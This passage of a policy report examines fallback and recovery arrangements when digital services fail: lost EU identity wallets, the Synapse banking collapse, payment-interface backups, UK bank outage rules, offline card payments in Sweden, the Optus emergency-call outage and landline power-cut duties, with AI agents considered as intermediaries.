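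After a theft, the wallet provider cancels the wallet, the issuer notices and cancels the record, and the bank then finds the record cancelled. If the issuer and the bank each check once a day, the thief could still use the record for almost two days after the wallet is cancelled. The rules set no maximum time for cancelling, but they require providers to publish their own timeframe and to tell the owner about a cancellation, and the reason for it, within 24 hours.

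Cancelling a wallet, like stopping an agent's payments, can harm the owner if the wrong person does it, so the separate login needs protection too.

### What comes back and what does not

Until she has a new wallet, she depends on her physical passport or identity card. If she lost that too, she needs a consulate.

At home she installs the wallet on a new phone and proves her identity again. The regulation allows this with a strong electronic identity, or with a slightly weaker one plus extra remote checks. A German identity card has a chip that can be used for this, but the temporary card that people receive while they wait for a replacement does not. She could show the temporary card at a counter and still be unable to set up her wallet for weeks. Estonians have a similar reason to keep their ID cards. RIA lists both the ID card and Mobile-ID as alternatives to the wallet, but Mobile-ID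 runs on the phone's SIM, so someone who loses the phone loses Mobile-ID too.

| Item | After the theft |
|---|---|
| Private key | Gone for good if it was in the phone, and the new wallet creates another |
| Identity record | The issuer provides a new one after checking who she is |
| Driving licence, diploma and similar documents | She asks each issuer again |
| Documents not tied to a key | An exported copy may still work |
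| Record of past uses | Gone, unless she exported it |
| Pseudonyms | Gone, unless she exported them and the new wallet accepts them |

Wallets must let owners export their data "where technically feasible", except for critical assets such as private keys. A backup can therefore show an owner who loses her wallet which documents she had, but issuers will have to replace most of them before she can use them again.

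The wallet keeps a record of each use, including the time, the other party and the data shared, which could help her find out what the thief did. In its *eIDAS quick analysis* (2024), the digital-rights group epicenter.works welcomed a change to the draft rules that kept this record only on the owner's device, because a copy on the provider's server would have exposed everyone's habits. This privacy protection is worth having, but it means she loses the evidence along with the phone. If the provider automatically stored an encrypted copy that it could not read, she would keep both the evidence and her privacy.

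Pseudonyms are the hardest loss to repair. A wallet can create a separate pseudonym for each website, so that the site recognises a returning visitor without knowing her name. If she loses the pseudonym, the state can confirm who she is, but the site has no record linking that identity to her account. She may lose the account permanently unless the site has its own recovery procedure.

Cryptocurrency wallets handle a lost phone differently. *VA-DAR* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that locks a backup of the owner's root secret with a passphrase and stores it publicly, so the owner can restore everything on a new phone with only an email address and the passphrase. But anyone who obtains the backup can keep guessing the passphrase indefinitely, and restoring the secret does not cancel the keys on the stolen phone. Cryptocurrency owners accept these risks because no issuer can replace what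 they lose, whereas a government can replace an identity record and so has little reason to let copies of the key exist.

### When a government suspends every wallet

A security breach can lock out everyone at once. If a breach makes a country's wallets unreliable, the regulation requires the government to suspend them without undue delay, and to withdraw them if it has not fixed the problem within three months.

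This is the right response to a flaw that lets impostors pose as anyone, and it resembles the British decision to close the benefits websites in November. DWP could keep paying people who had no working login, but a bank or clinic that depended on the wallet would immediately need another way to recognise its customers. An AI agent would also stop wherever it needed the wallet, because wallets must operate "under the sole control of the user" and the owner has to approve each use. People who never installed a wallet would notice nothing, but the routes they use would have to serve everyone else too.

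### What "voluntary" means in Article 5a

When the European Parliament approved the regulation, it described the wallet as "strictly voluntary" (*MEPs back plans for an EU-wide digital wallet*). Article 5a(15) makes this binding. Access to public and private services, access to the labour market and the freedom to run a business may not "in any way be restricted or made disadvantageous" for people without a wallet. People must still be able to use services through "other existing identification and authentication means".

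The last phrase is weak because another app could count as an existing means, and so could a card that needs a reader and a computer. The paragraph protects people who prefer a different login more clearly than it protects people who have no device. It does not mention counters, phone lines or staff, or identify anyone to whom a refused person can complain.

If an office's counter opens only two mornings a week, wallet users can apply at any hour, while everyone else has perhaps eight hours a week. The office could reply that people without a wallet can log in with an identity card, or that its hours were the same before the wallet existed. The first reply works only for people who have a card reader. The second fails if the office cut its hours because the wallet had reduced demand, since that would leave people without a wallet worse off. The wording "in any way" favours the applicant in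 either case, but no court has settled how far it goes. The office could avoid the dispute by offering urgent appointments outside those hours, for example to someone whose benefit claim is due on Monday when the counter next opens on Tuesday.

A charge for paper is easier to judge when identification is considered separately from delivery. Suppose an office charges 10 euros for a printed certificate and nothing for a digital one. If wallet users also pay for a printout, and anyone who proves their identity at the counter can have the certificate emailed free, the office is charging for paper. If only people without a wallet end up paying, the office is charging them for not having one, which the article forbids even if the office calls the arrangement a discount for wallet users.

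An employer's preference for the wallet is the hardest to police. An advertisement might say that applicants may send diplomas by any means but that the company prefers the wallet, because it can then verify them in seconds. No rule excludes the other applicants, but if a recruiter with 300 applications reads the verified ones first, a good candidate with a paper diploma may never get an interview or learn why. The employer could avoid this by checking diplomas only after choosing whom to hire, when a slow check no longer affects the choice.

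Malaysia's national login, MyDigital ID, shows the risk of such small preferences. It is formally optional but is becoming essential to more services, while technical problems test public trust, according to *Malaysia and MyDigital ID* (Liang, 2026). This can happen without anyone deciding to make a login compulsory. If each office drops its old login because most of its own users have moved, a person who needs ten offices loses the old route at all ten. Article 5a(15) applies to each service separately, so it can stop this earlier than a general promise that nobody will be forced to sign up, but only if someone checks each service.

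### Rights to a counter, and what they cost

Some places have gone further than the regulation. The Brussels region adopted an ordinance in January 2024 that moves its public services online but requires public bodies to keep in-person, telephone and postal contact. In Switzerland, voters in the canton of Geneva added a right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life, to their constitution in June 2023, with about 94 per cent in favour. The canton of Neuchâtel followed in November 2024.

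The Swiss provisions are broader, but a person in Brussels may find it easier to prove a breach, for example by showing that an office doesn't answer its phone. Under the Swiss provisions, a court would first have to decide what an offline life requires. None of these laws would require a private employer or shop to keep a counter.

Opponents of such rights argue that keeping several channels open wastes money. The British Cabinet Office estimated in 2012 that an online transaction cost government about a twentieth as much as one by phone, a thirtieth as much as one by post and a fiftieth as much as one in person. The figures are old, but the ranking of the channels is unlikely to have changed.

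The cost per visit does not show how much an office would save by closing its last counter. Suppose a counter costs 60,000 euros a year and serves 6,000 people, or 10 euros a visit. If nine in ten move online, the cost rises to 100 euros a visit, although the office spends no more than before. Closing the counter saves 60,000 euros, minus whatever relatives, charities and other offices then spend helping the remaining 600 people, who are likely to be those who find the website hardest. If five offices shared the counter and each had 600 such visitors, the cost would fall to 20 euros a visit. These numbers are invented, but most offices could substitute their own.

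The other objection is that parallel channels slow reform, because officials have to write every new rule twice and have less reason to finish the digital version. This is partly true, particularly for paper forms that staff retype by hand. But officials have attributed the wallet's own delay to certification and procurement, not to keeping counters open. A second channel also does not have to be a complete copy of the first. A clerk can fill in the online form for a visitor, which avoids writing the rules twice. Because the clerk cannot do this when the website fails, the office also needs a short paper form for urgent requests and staff who know how to use it.

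## Banking, the Synapse collapse and the duty to keep a fallback

A clerk with a paper form can help a customer only if someone still has the customer's records. In May 2024, customers of several American finance apps lost access to their savings because Synapse Financial Technologies, the company that recorded who owned what, had stopped operating. The banks holding the money stayed open throughout. The case involves no AI agent, but Synapse stood between people and their banks, as an agent does.

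### What Synapse did

An app that wants to offer savings accounts needs a bank to hold the deposits, and Synapse supplied the software that connected the two. Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, later became the bankrupt company's court-appointed trustee. McWilliams (2024), in *Chapter 11 Trustee's Second Status Report*, reports that Synapse had opened accounts for about 100 apps and their users since 2014. By the end, American Bank, AMG National Trust, Evolve Bank & Trust and Lineage Bank held the deposits.

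Most of the money was in "for benefit of" accounts, each of which pools many people's deposits under one account number. The app showed a customer her own balance, while the bank saw a pool of perhaps 60 million dollars. Synapse's ledger recorded how much of the pool belonged to her.

### Why the money stayed frozen

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and asked the court to approve the sale of its business for $9.7 million. The buyer withdrew on 9 May, after a settlement between Synapse and Evolve fell through. Four days later, Evolve told the court that it had lost access to Synapse's computer systems and had to freeze customers' accounts. When the trustee took over on 24 May, Synapse had no staff and no money.

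A later report by the trustee, published by her law firm, Cravath (2024), shows that the four banks held $219,049,826 on the day she was appointed. Deposit insurance did not help, because it pays out when a bank fails and none of them had.

The banks stopped paying because they did not trust the ledger, which showed more money in some pools than they had found there. Suppose the ledger lists three customers with $50, $30 and $20, but the pool contains only $80. If the bank pays in full, whoever asks last may get nothing. It could pay everyone 80 per cent, but if the mistake is in the first customer's balance, the other two lose money they are owed. The bank therefore has reason to pay nobody until it knows which entry is wrong.

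Nobody had the authority to break the deadlock either. McWilliams controlled Synapse's own property, but the company's contracts with the banks gave it no right to customers' deposits, so she could not order the banks to pay. The banks could pay, but each had only part of the information, and when she arrived they had no arrangement for sharing data.

The trustee was also locked out of Synapse's systems on Amazon's cloud. Only two former engineers knew the master credentials, and neither had answered her messages by mid-June, so she had to ask Amazon for another way in. Amazon and MongoDB, which hosted the ledger database, kept their services running although Synapse had fallen behind on its bills. If they had cut Synapse off, as suppliers often do when a customer doesn't pay, the main evidence of who owned the $219 million could have been lost.

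A smaller group of customers had money outside the pools, in ordinary demand deposit accounts. Within three weeks of the trustee's appointment, all the banks considered those accounts fully matched, with no reported shortfall. Evolve had already paid out about $4 million of the $6.4 million it held in them. The bankruptcy and missing staff affected both groups, so the pooling and the doubtful ledger behind it explain much of the difference.

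Customers suffered while the banks compared records. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over Fund* (2025) describes David Schulzinger, who put about $53,000 into Yotta, a savings app that offered a chance to win cash prizes, when his wife had a health emergency in 2023. He lost access to his account the following year. In a letter to regulators quoted in PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*, the trustee wrote that many customers were "unable to pay for basic living expenses and food".

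### How much was missing

The banks held $219 million in frozen deposits that they could not safely hand over. The missing money is a separate problem. It appeared in the ledger, but the banks did not have it, and estimates of the amount vary. The table takes the trustee's figures from her second report and the others from Mikula (2025), *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout*.

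| Who made the estimate | Missing amount |
|---|---|
| The trustee, first report, June 2024 | $85 million |
| The trustee, second report, a week later | $65–96 million |
| The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), 2025 | $60–90 million |
| Finra, which polices brokers | About $92 million at one bank, apparently Evolve |
| Early court filings ($265 million owed, $219 million held) | $46 million |

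The trustee gave a range because it was unclear whether about $31 million in interest and rebate payments at some of the banks belonged to customers.

The companies blame one another. Evolve hired the consultancy Ankura to trace the money, and reports in its *Update on Ledger Reconciliation and Release of End User Funds* that Synapse's ledgers contradicted Synapse's own transaction data. Sankaet Pathak, Synapse's former chief executive, says the shortfall is at Evolve and attributes it to technical faults and the departure of a large client. Going into 2025, Evolve complained that none of the other three banks had agreed to share the data needed to finish the reconciliation.

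The trustee concluded that the gap existed before the bankruptcy. But she wrote in a 2025 filing, quoted in PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*, that its exact size and sources "have not been clearly established". She gave the banks copies of the ledger and some related files. According to *Chapter 11 Trustee's Sixteenth Status Report* (McWilliams, 2025), nobody came forward to take custody of the rest of the data or pay for keeping it.

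Outside checks had not caught the problem in time. Mikula obtained audit opinions showing that Evolve's accounts received a clean result every year from 2021 to 2024. Yet in a November 2022 email, Evolve and Synapse discussed differences of hundreds of millions of dollars between their records. In early 2024 Synapse pointed out that a list of accounts Evolve had sent for the audit included 113 that Synapse did not recognise and omitted 29 that it expected.

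### What customers got back

The trustee reported that by April 2025 the banks had paid out the vast majority of the $219 million. Customers whose balances fell in the gap were still waiting. The judge dismissed the bankruptcy case in November 2025, 19 months after the collapse, because Synapse had no money to continue it. Banking Dive, a trade news site, found customers posting that week that they were still owed $10,000, $30,000 and, in one case, $63,000.

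The customers' remaining hope was a CFPB fund for victims. In August 2025 the agency sued Synapse for failing to keep adequate records of where customers' money was, and collected a one-dollar penalty. The penalty was necessary because the fund can compensate only people harmed in a case that ended in one. On 28 November the CFPB set aside $46,248,291 for them, according to its *Civil Penalty Fund*.

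How the agency arrived at that sum is unclear. It equals the $46 million difference in the early court filings, though Mikula warns that this may be a coincidence. If the real gap is $92 million, the money would cover half of it.

The CFPB's Civil Penalty Fund could hardly have paid Synapse's customers more. American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims* reported a balance of $118.9 million, but that matches the September 2024 balance, including money tied up in appeals. The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026) shows that only $47.3 million was available by 30 September 2025, and Synapse's customers received 98 per cent of it.

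They were also lucky with the timing of the judgment. When the fund is short, its administrator considers cases from the most recent six-month period first. The Synapse judgment came on 12 September, 18 days before one of those periods closed. Victims of a credit-repair company, whose case was older, were still $694 million short after the May 2025 allocation and got nothing in November.

The money set aside may take a long time to reach customers. Mikula calculated that in past cases the CFPB took an average of 682 days from final judgment to first payment. At that pace, payments would start in late July 2027, more than three years after the freeze. They might start sooner because the agency often uses the same payment company that Evolve hired to reach these customers. The annual report, published in March 2026, did not list Synapse among the payouts due to begin by that September, although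 it mainly covers the year before the allocation.

### A rule for the next Synapse

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed, in *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), that banks with such pooled accounts keep records of each person's share. Another company could keep the records if the bank had continuous access to them, checked them against its own totals every day and got an independent check each year, according to the law firm Fenwick's *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts*. The FDIC's then chairman said the purpose was to let a bank pay depositors "even if the third party fails", as PYMNTS reports in *FDIC Proposes Rule to Strengthen Banks’ Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts*.

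Continuous access would have let Evolve read the ledger on the day it was locked out of Synapse's systems. Daily checks would have exposed the gap while it was small. The annual check looks weaker, given Evolve's clean audits, though a review of one ledger is narrower and more thorough than an audit of a whole bank. Fenwick expects the rule to raise costs for both banks and apps.

The proposal then stalled. In March 2025 the FDIC's new leadership withdrew several of its predecessors' proposals. It did not withdraw this one or say what it would do with it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025) noted.

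Britain has gone further for payment companies that are not banks. Since May 2026 they have had to check customers' money against their records at least once each working day, and keep a file of the documents that somebody winding up the company would need.

### Where an AI agent differs

Synapse was a single point of failure because it alone held the record of which customers owned which money, and nobody else could rebuild that record quickly. Customers were locked out of deposits that banks were holding, and they would have been locked out even if no money had been missing. Any intermediary that holds the only such record can cause the same lockout without losing or stealing money.

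By contrast, if the provider of an agent that only sends instructions went bankrupt overnight, the user's bank would still have an account in her own name and could tell her the balance over the phone. She would lose a convenient way to use the money but could still access it.

She might lose other records, though. If only the agent's provider has a record of which payments are due and which insurer the agent chose, her rent could go unpaid even though her money is available. A monthly summary, like the one that would have helped self-employed claimants in November, would prevent most of this.

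The comparison with Synapse becomes exact if the provider takes deposits. For example, an assistant could ask each user to load $200 for it to spend, pool the money in one bank account and keep the only record of who has spent what. That record would serve the same function as Synapse's ledger. A regulator could test for this by asking the bank to state one customer's balance without contacting the provider.

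### The fallback for apps that read bank accounts

European law already requires a backup for one kind of intermediary. Since 2019, EU banks have had to let licensed apps read a customer's account or start a payment from it, if the customer agrees. Most banks built a separate connection for these apps, called a dedicated interface. Article 33 of the technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, covers what happens when that interface fails.

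The bank must plan for failures and tell the apps what alternatives they can use. If five requests in a row go unanswered for 30 seconds each, the apps may presume that the dedicated connection is down. They may then use the same online banking pages that customers see until the connection recovers. They must identify themselves and keep a log of the data they access.

The duty to keep a fallback protects competition as well as reliability. A bank has little incentive to maintain a good connection for companies that want its customers. If those companies can use the bank's ordinary customer interface when the connection fails, the bank gains nothing by neglecting the connection.

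In practice, a large exemption weakened the rule. A national regulator can excuse a bank from providing the fallback if apps have used its dedicated connection widely for at least three months, the connection performs as required and the bank fixes faults quickly. Many banks obtained this exemption. If the connection later has problems for more than two weeks, the regulator must withdraw the exemption, and the bank then has up to two months to build the fallback. An app and its users could therefore wait up to about ten weeks. The exemption lets a bank with a good record operate without a second route, although the AI outages in September showed that services with good records can still fail.

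Even where the fallback exists, a common-cause failure can disable it too. Online banking and the dedicated interface use the same account records, so the fallback does not help when the bank itself is down.

### What the Payment Services Regulation changes

The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The European Commission proposed it in June 2023, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. Article 33 still applies in December 2026 because firms get a long transition period after the regulation is published.

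Under the Commission's proposal, banks would no longer have to maintain a permanent second connection. If the dedicated connection fails, the bank must offer an effective alternative without delay, such as its online banking pages. If it doesn't, the app can ask the national regulator for permission to use those pages. This saves banks the cost of a backup, though most had already avoided building one. Banks can test a permanent fallback in advance, but under the proposal an app may discover only during an outage that the alternative does not work.

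Two other changes matter more to a person who is locked out. The agreement gives customers of payment firms access to human support, so that a chatbot cannot be the only way to report a problem, as the owners who lost Instagram accounts in 2026 complained it was. This duty will help customers more if the person who answers can act on the problem, which OpenAI's support staff could not do once the company had issued a final decision.

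The other concerns logins. The proposal would require every payment firm to give all its customers, including older people, people with disabilities and those with few digital skills, at least one usable way of passing the security check for payments. The check could not depend on owning a smartphone. This is more concrete than the digital identity wallet's promise of "other existing" means of identification, which another app might satisfy. A bank could comply by offering a small code-generating device or a card reader. Either would still work for a customer whose phone had been stolen, provided she already had it at home.

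### Britain's limit on how long a service may be down

British regulators instead left the choice of backup to the firms. Since March 2022, banks, insurers and many payment companies have had to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest disruption the service can undergo before it causes customers intolerable harm or threatens the financial system. By 31 March 2025, firms had to be able to stay within these tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, including the failure of a supplier.

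The reasoning is that outages will happen however much a firm spends on preventing them. Asking how long customers can cope without making payments focuses firms on recovery and on substitutes such as branches.

The banks still had far to go just before the deadline. In March 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published replies from nine of the largest banks and building societies, which reported 158 technology failures between January 2023 and February 2025, lasting at least 803 hours in total. That is an average of about 41 hours a year for each firm and a little over five hours for each failure. Some failures affected only a few customers or one function, so the figures overstate the time when nobody could bank.

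Bank outages can happen when customers most need access. Barclays had a major failure on 31 January 2025, which was payday for many workers and the deadline for filing tax returns. The bank told the committee that more than half of attempted online payments failed and that it expected to pay between £5 million and £7.5 million in compensation.

A time limit for each disruption does not restrict how often disruptions happen, so a bank with a two-day limit could fail for five hours every fortnight without breaching it. Firms must justify their limits to regulators but need not publish them, even though the figure would help customers decide how much cash to keep at home.

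The rule's strength is that it counts a reduced service as progress. An American case, outside the British rules, shows how this can work. In September 2026, a Wyoming bank had been offline for a week after a cyber incident, with its website down and no date for its return (Pape, 2026, *Wyoming bank has been offline a week due to cyber incident*). Seven of its eight offices were open, and customers could still spend up to $1,000 a day on their debit cards. The cap limited losses from payments the bank might be unable to check, while still letting people buy food and fuel.

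### The right to an account, and to notice before it closes

None of these backups helps someone who has no bank account. The EU's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives everyone legally resident in the Union, including asylum seekers and people without a fixed address, the right to a basic account for depositing and withdrawing cash, paying by card, and making transfers and direct debits. The bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application, and it can charge no more than a reasonable fee. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU and applies it to its largest banks.

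The directive also allows a bank to close a basic account only for listed reasons, such as deliberate use for crime, false information in the application, or two years without a transaction. The bank must give two months' notice and an explanation for some of these, but it can close the account at once for crime or false information.

One of the listed reasons works against resilience because it allows the bank to close a basic account if the customer later opens another payment account in the same country that offers the same services. During the attack on the British benefits system, a minister suggested that people consider opening a second account as a backup. A person with a basic account who did so could give the bank grounds to close it, possibly while their pension was still being paid into it.

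Despite this right, about 900,000 adults in Britain had no current account, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey. Some prefer cash, but others may not know about basic accounts or cannot produce the documents a bank wants. Banks must also refuse an account if opening it would break money laundering rules, which gives cautious employees a reason to turn away anyone with unusual papers.

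British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in the financial year 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures the Authority released in 2023. As with Anthropic's bans, the totals don't show how many closures were mistakes.

In response, the British government now requires a bank or other payment firm to give a customer at least 90 days' notice, up from two months, before ending an open-ended contract. The firm must give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision, and explain how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can order the firm to put things right. The rule has exceptions, for instance where the firm suspects serious crime.

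The new period applies only to contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. Most current accounts are older than that and keep the two-month period, so the rule will take years to cover the majority of customers. It is too early to measure its effect on closures.

Notice also doesn't help customers recover money that a bank has frozen. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. Horn says Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it, and that 18 months later he was still trying to get the money out. He is suing the bank. Ninety days' notice would have let him move his payments elsewhere, but if the bank suspected a crime, an exception like Britain's might have removed the notice in his case too. A deadline for the bank to release the money or explain the freeze to a court would help someone in his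 position more than notice.

### Paying by card when the network is down

Sweden has reason to worry about network failures because its shops take little cash. The Riksbank, the country's central bank, set a deadline of 1 July 2026 for enabling people to buy essentials such as food, medicine and fuel by card when data connections are down. Card issuers, card networks, shops and payment processors agreed to make the necessary changes.

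Normally a shop's terminal gets the bank's approval for each purchase. Without a connection, the terminal can check the card's chip and the chip can check the PIN. The terminal then stores the purchase and sends it when the network returns. Until then, the shop cannot check whether the account is empty or the owner has reported the card stolen. A ceiling on offline spending limits the resulting losses, and the PIN stops most thieves. Restricting the scheme to essential goods reduces the risk further, because it excludes goods such as electronics that thieves prefer.

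The July date was a target for an industry agreement and did not give customers a legal right to pay offline in a particular shop. An offline payment goes through only if the shop has updated its terminal and the processor, card network and issuer all allow offline purchases of that kind. A test with the connection switched off is therefore better evidence of readiness than the Riksbank's announcement, and a shop can run one in a few minutes before it opens.

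The plan depends on the physical card and its PIN, so it would not help a customer who has stopped carrying a card because an agent or phone handles every payment. Offline payment also works only if the terminal has power or a charged battery.

### Which duties reach the provider of an agent

| Duty | Who owes it | Does it reach an agent's provider today? |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback interface (EU) | Banks and others that hold payment accounts | It protects a licensed provider, but does not make it offer users another route |
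| Impact tolerance (Britain) | Banks, insurers and many payment firms | Only if the provider is itself such a firm |
| Basic account (EU and Britain) | Banks | No |
| Notice before closure (Britain) | Banks and payment firms | Only for a payment account, not for a chatbot login |
| Offline card payment (Sweden) | The card industry, by agreement | No |
| Human support and login without a smartphone (EU) | Payment firms, once the new regulation applies | Not yet, and then only if it is a payment firm |

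The provider's legal status therefore matters more than what its software does. In the EU, a company normally needs a licence to start payments from a customer's account at another bank or to collect data from that account. A company generally does not need one if it only supplies technical support to a licensed payment firm and never holds the money. An assistant that fills a shopping basket and passes the order to a licensed wallet may not need a licence, even though the user sees it as making the payment.

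A company's size does not bring it within these rules either. An assistant with 100 million users could stop for a week without breaching any impact tolerance, while a small payment firm that did the same would have to explain itself to its regulator. Britain can close part of this gap, because since January 2025 its financial regulators have had powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial sector. An AI company could be designated because banks depended on its model, but the powers protect those banks and would not oblige the company to help a member of the public who had lost her login.

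A bank that builds an agent into its own app remains responsible for the service, whichever company made the model. If the model stops, the bank has to restore payments within its limit, perhaps just by bringing back the old menu. If the customer were using an outside assistant and it stopped, her bank would still be working normally by every official measure.

Suppose the outside assistant's provider closes her account on a Friday. If she lives in the EU, the provider may owe her a statement of reasons under the Digital Services Act, depending on why it closed the account. None of the duties in the table require it to give her notice or a second way to reach her bills. Her bank still has to serve her, so she can pay on Monday if she has kept a way to log in without the assistant and knows what is due.

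## Emergency calls, disconnection and suppliers of last resort

An AI provider can usually close a customer's account without offering a substitute. Phone and electricity customers have had stronger rights for decades. Phone companies have to carry emergency calls. Utilities often have to warn customers and hear their objections before cutting them off. When a British energy supplier goes bankrupt, the regulator moves its customers to another one. None of these precedents involves an AI agent, but each has existed long enough for us to judge what it costs and where it fails.

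### How Optus lost emergency calls for 14 hours

On 18 September 2025 Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, stopped carrying most calls to Triple Zero (000), the national emergency number, from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. Ordinary calls still worked. Optus's board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, and TelSoc's *News and Events*, a telecommunications newsletter, describes the review in detail.

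Nokia, an Optus contractor, was upgrading the software on 18 firewalls, which filter traffic inside the network. The first 15 upgrades succeeded. For the sixteenth, an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution", although six earlier upgrades of this type of firewall had not needed it. Isolation is safe only after the traffic has been diverted, but Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that left out this step, and three reviewers missed the omission.

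Shortly after midnight, Nokia locked an Optus gateway that connects calls. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then registered through other gateways. Emergency calls needed a fresh registration each time, and most did not get one. Of 605 emergency call attempts, 84 connected by another path within Optus, 66 connected through the rival networks Telstra and TPG, and 455 never connected.

Alarms went off within minutes, but Nokia's staff assumed the first was a side effect of the work, and nobody investigated the second. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in individual states. From 10.13 a.m., five customers rang to report that they could not reach Triple Zero. Call-centre staff followed a script about immediate danger and escalated none of the reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1.31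 p.m. At 2.20 p.m., it told Nokia to unlock the gateway.

Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, did not notice a problem either. It learned of the outage from Optus's televised press conference, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The receiving end has no record of a call that never arrives, just as a landlord's bank cannot detect that an agent has failed to send the rent.

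Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that Optus first linked four deaths to the outage, but later said police had connected only two. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, so nobody has established whether a working line would have saved either person.

Schott blamed carelessness and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about the review, objects that the engineer followed the chosen procedure exactly, and that the procedure was wrong. The objection is persuasive. Telling staff to be more careful would not have corrected a faulty instruction that three people had approved, but test calls would probably have exposed it. With three in four calls failing, the chance of three independent test calls all succeeding was about 1 in 64.

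### Why the calls did not move to another network

Australian phones are supposed to use any available network for an emergency call when their own cannot carry it, a process called "camp-on". In September 2025 the phones could still reach an Optus mast, so each phone had to detect that the call was not connecting and then try another network.

A timer in the network limited how long a phone kept trying before it gave up and looked for an alternative. Other Australian companies set theirs to between 150 and 600 seconds. Optus had cut its limit from 600 seconds to 10 so that some Google Pixel 6A phones, which could not reconnect after a failed emergency call, could retry sooner. During the outage, the short timer appears to have made phones less likely to switch successfully. Optus has since restored the 600-second limit.

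In laboratory tests, an Apple phone that received a rejection within ten seconds usually tried a second address and often got through. If it received no answer, it began looking for a 3G network, which no longer exists in Australia. Some phones then found another company's network after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Schott thought that few people in an emergency would wait that long in silence, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*. This probably explains part of the failure, but Schott also found that phones of the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and called for further investigation.

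### The legal response

New rules took effect on 1 November 2025. Under the communications regulator's guidance, ACMA's *Access to the emergency call service during network outages*, a company must shut down, or "wilt", a mast that has lost all connection to its core network and cannot carry emergency calls. Phones then look for another network. This rule may not have applied to the September outage, because the Optus masts were still carrying ordinary calls. Two other requirements fit that outage better. Companies must keep their equipment from impeding camp-on during an outage, and must test that emergency calls get through, including over other networks.

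Parliament also created a Triple Zero Custodian, an office that can make phone companies fix problems, and raised the maximum penalty from A$10 million to A$30 million (iTnews, *Labor passes new triple zero laws*, 2025). Tests of how phones behave across networks began that November and will take place twice a year (Triple Zero Custodian, 2026).

The regulator sued Optus Mobile in July 2026, alleging that it broke two obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026), more than the 605 attempts Schott reported. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per contravention, so the total could reach about A$500 million if the court counts the two obligations separately. Optus and related companies had already paid more than A$12 million over an outage in November 2023, but this did not prevent another outage.

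In September 2026 a Senate committee went further, asking the government to consider transferring the central Triple Zero service from Telstra to a public authority. It also called for mandatory roaming between networks and automatic compensation. Labor senators opposed the roaming proposal, and Coalition senators wanted to wait for a competition inquiry, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. Public ownership would change who answers the calls, but it would not by itself prevent failures like the one at Optus, where calls were lost before they reached Telstra.

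Emergency calls have continued to fail. On 8 July 2026 a Telstra outage affected more than 600 of them, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*. On 11 September Optus had another fault, lasting about 76 minutes, in which 46 callers could not reach Triple Zero. This time Optus knew whose calls had failed and gave the cases to the police, who checked on the callers and found that nobody needed further help (Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026)).

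An equivalent duty for an AI service would first require that emergency calls not depend on the agent. If someone types "call an ambulance", ordinary code on the phone should open the dialler at once, even when the AI model is not responding. The agent should also report its own failure within seconds, because a user can't tell from a spinning icon that a request has failed. The provider would test and monitor each essential function separately, because a hundred failed prescription refills would go unnoticed among millions of successful chats. It would also keep a list of failed urgent requests so that a person could follow them up.

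### Britain's phone lines and the power cut

On a traditional British landline, the telephone exchange powers a corded phone through the copper wire, so the phone works when the house has no power. A phone on an internet line needs a router, which runs on the house's electricity. A power cut can therefore cause an emergency and also remove the means of reporting it, which is a common-cause failure.

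Under 2018 guidance from Ofcom, the communications regulator, providers must offer at least one way to call the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut, free of charge to customers who depend on their landline. This might be a battery for the router, or a mobile phone if the home has a signal.

An hour of battery backup covers most power cuts but not the worst. Storm Arwen cut power to about a million British homes in November 2021, and almost 4,000 had none for more than a week. A longer-lasting battery costs more, and most households with a mobile signal would never need it, but an isolated house with no signal might need days of backup.

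About 1.8 million people in Britain, many of them old or disabled, have telecare alarms that let them reach a monitoring centre by pressing a pendant or pulling a cord. Many older alarms send tones along the phone line. An internet connection can distort these tones even when the power is on, and a customer might not find out until they need help after a fall.

After serious incidents in 2023, the main phone companies agreed to stop moving customers against their will. Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million in December 2025 for failures that included disconnecting telecare customers who had not responded to its messages about the move. Silence was poor evidence of consent, because people who are ill or confused are less likely to reply and more likely to need their alarms.

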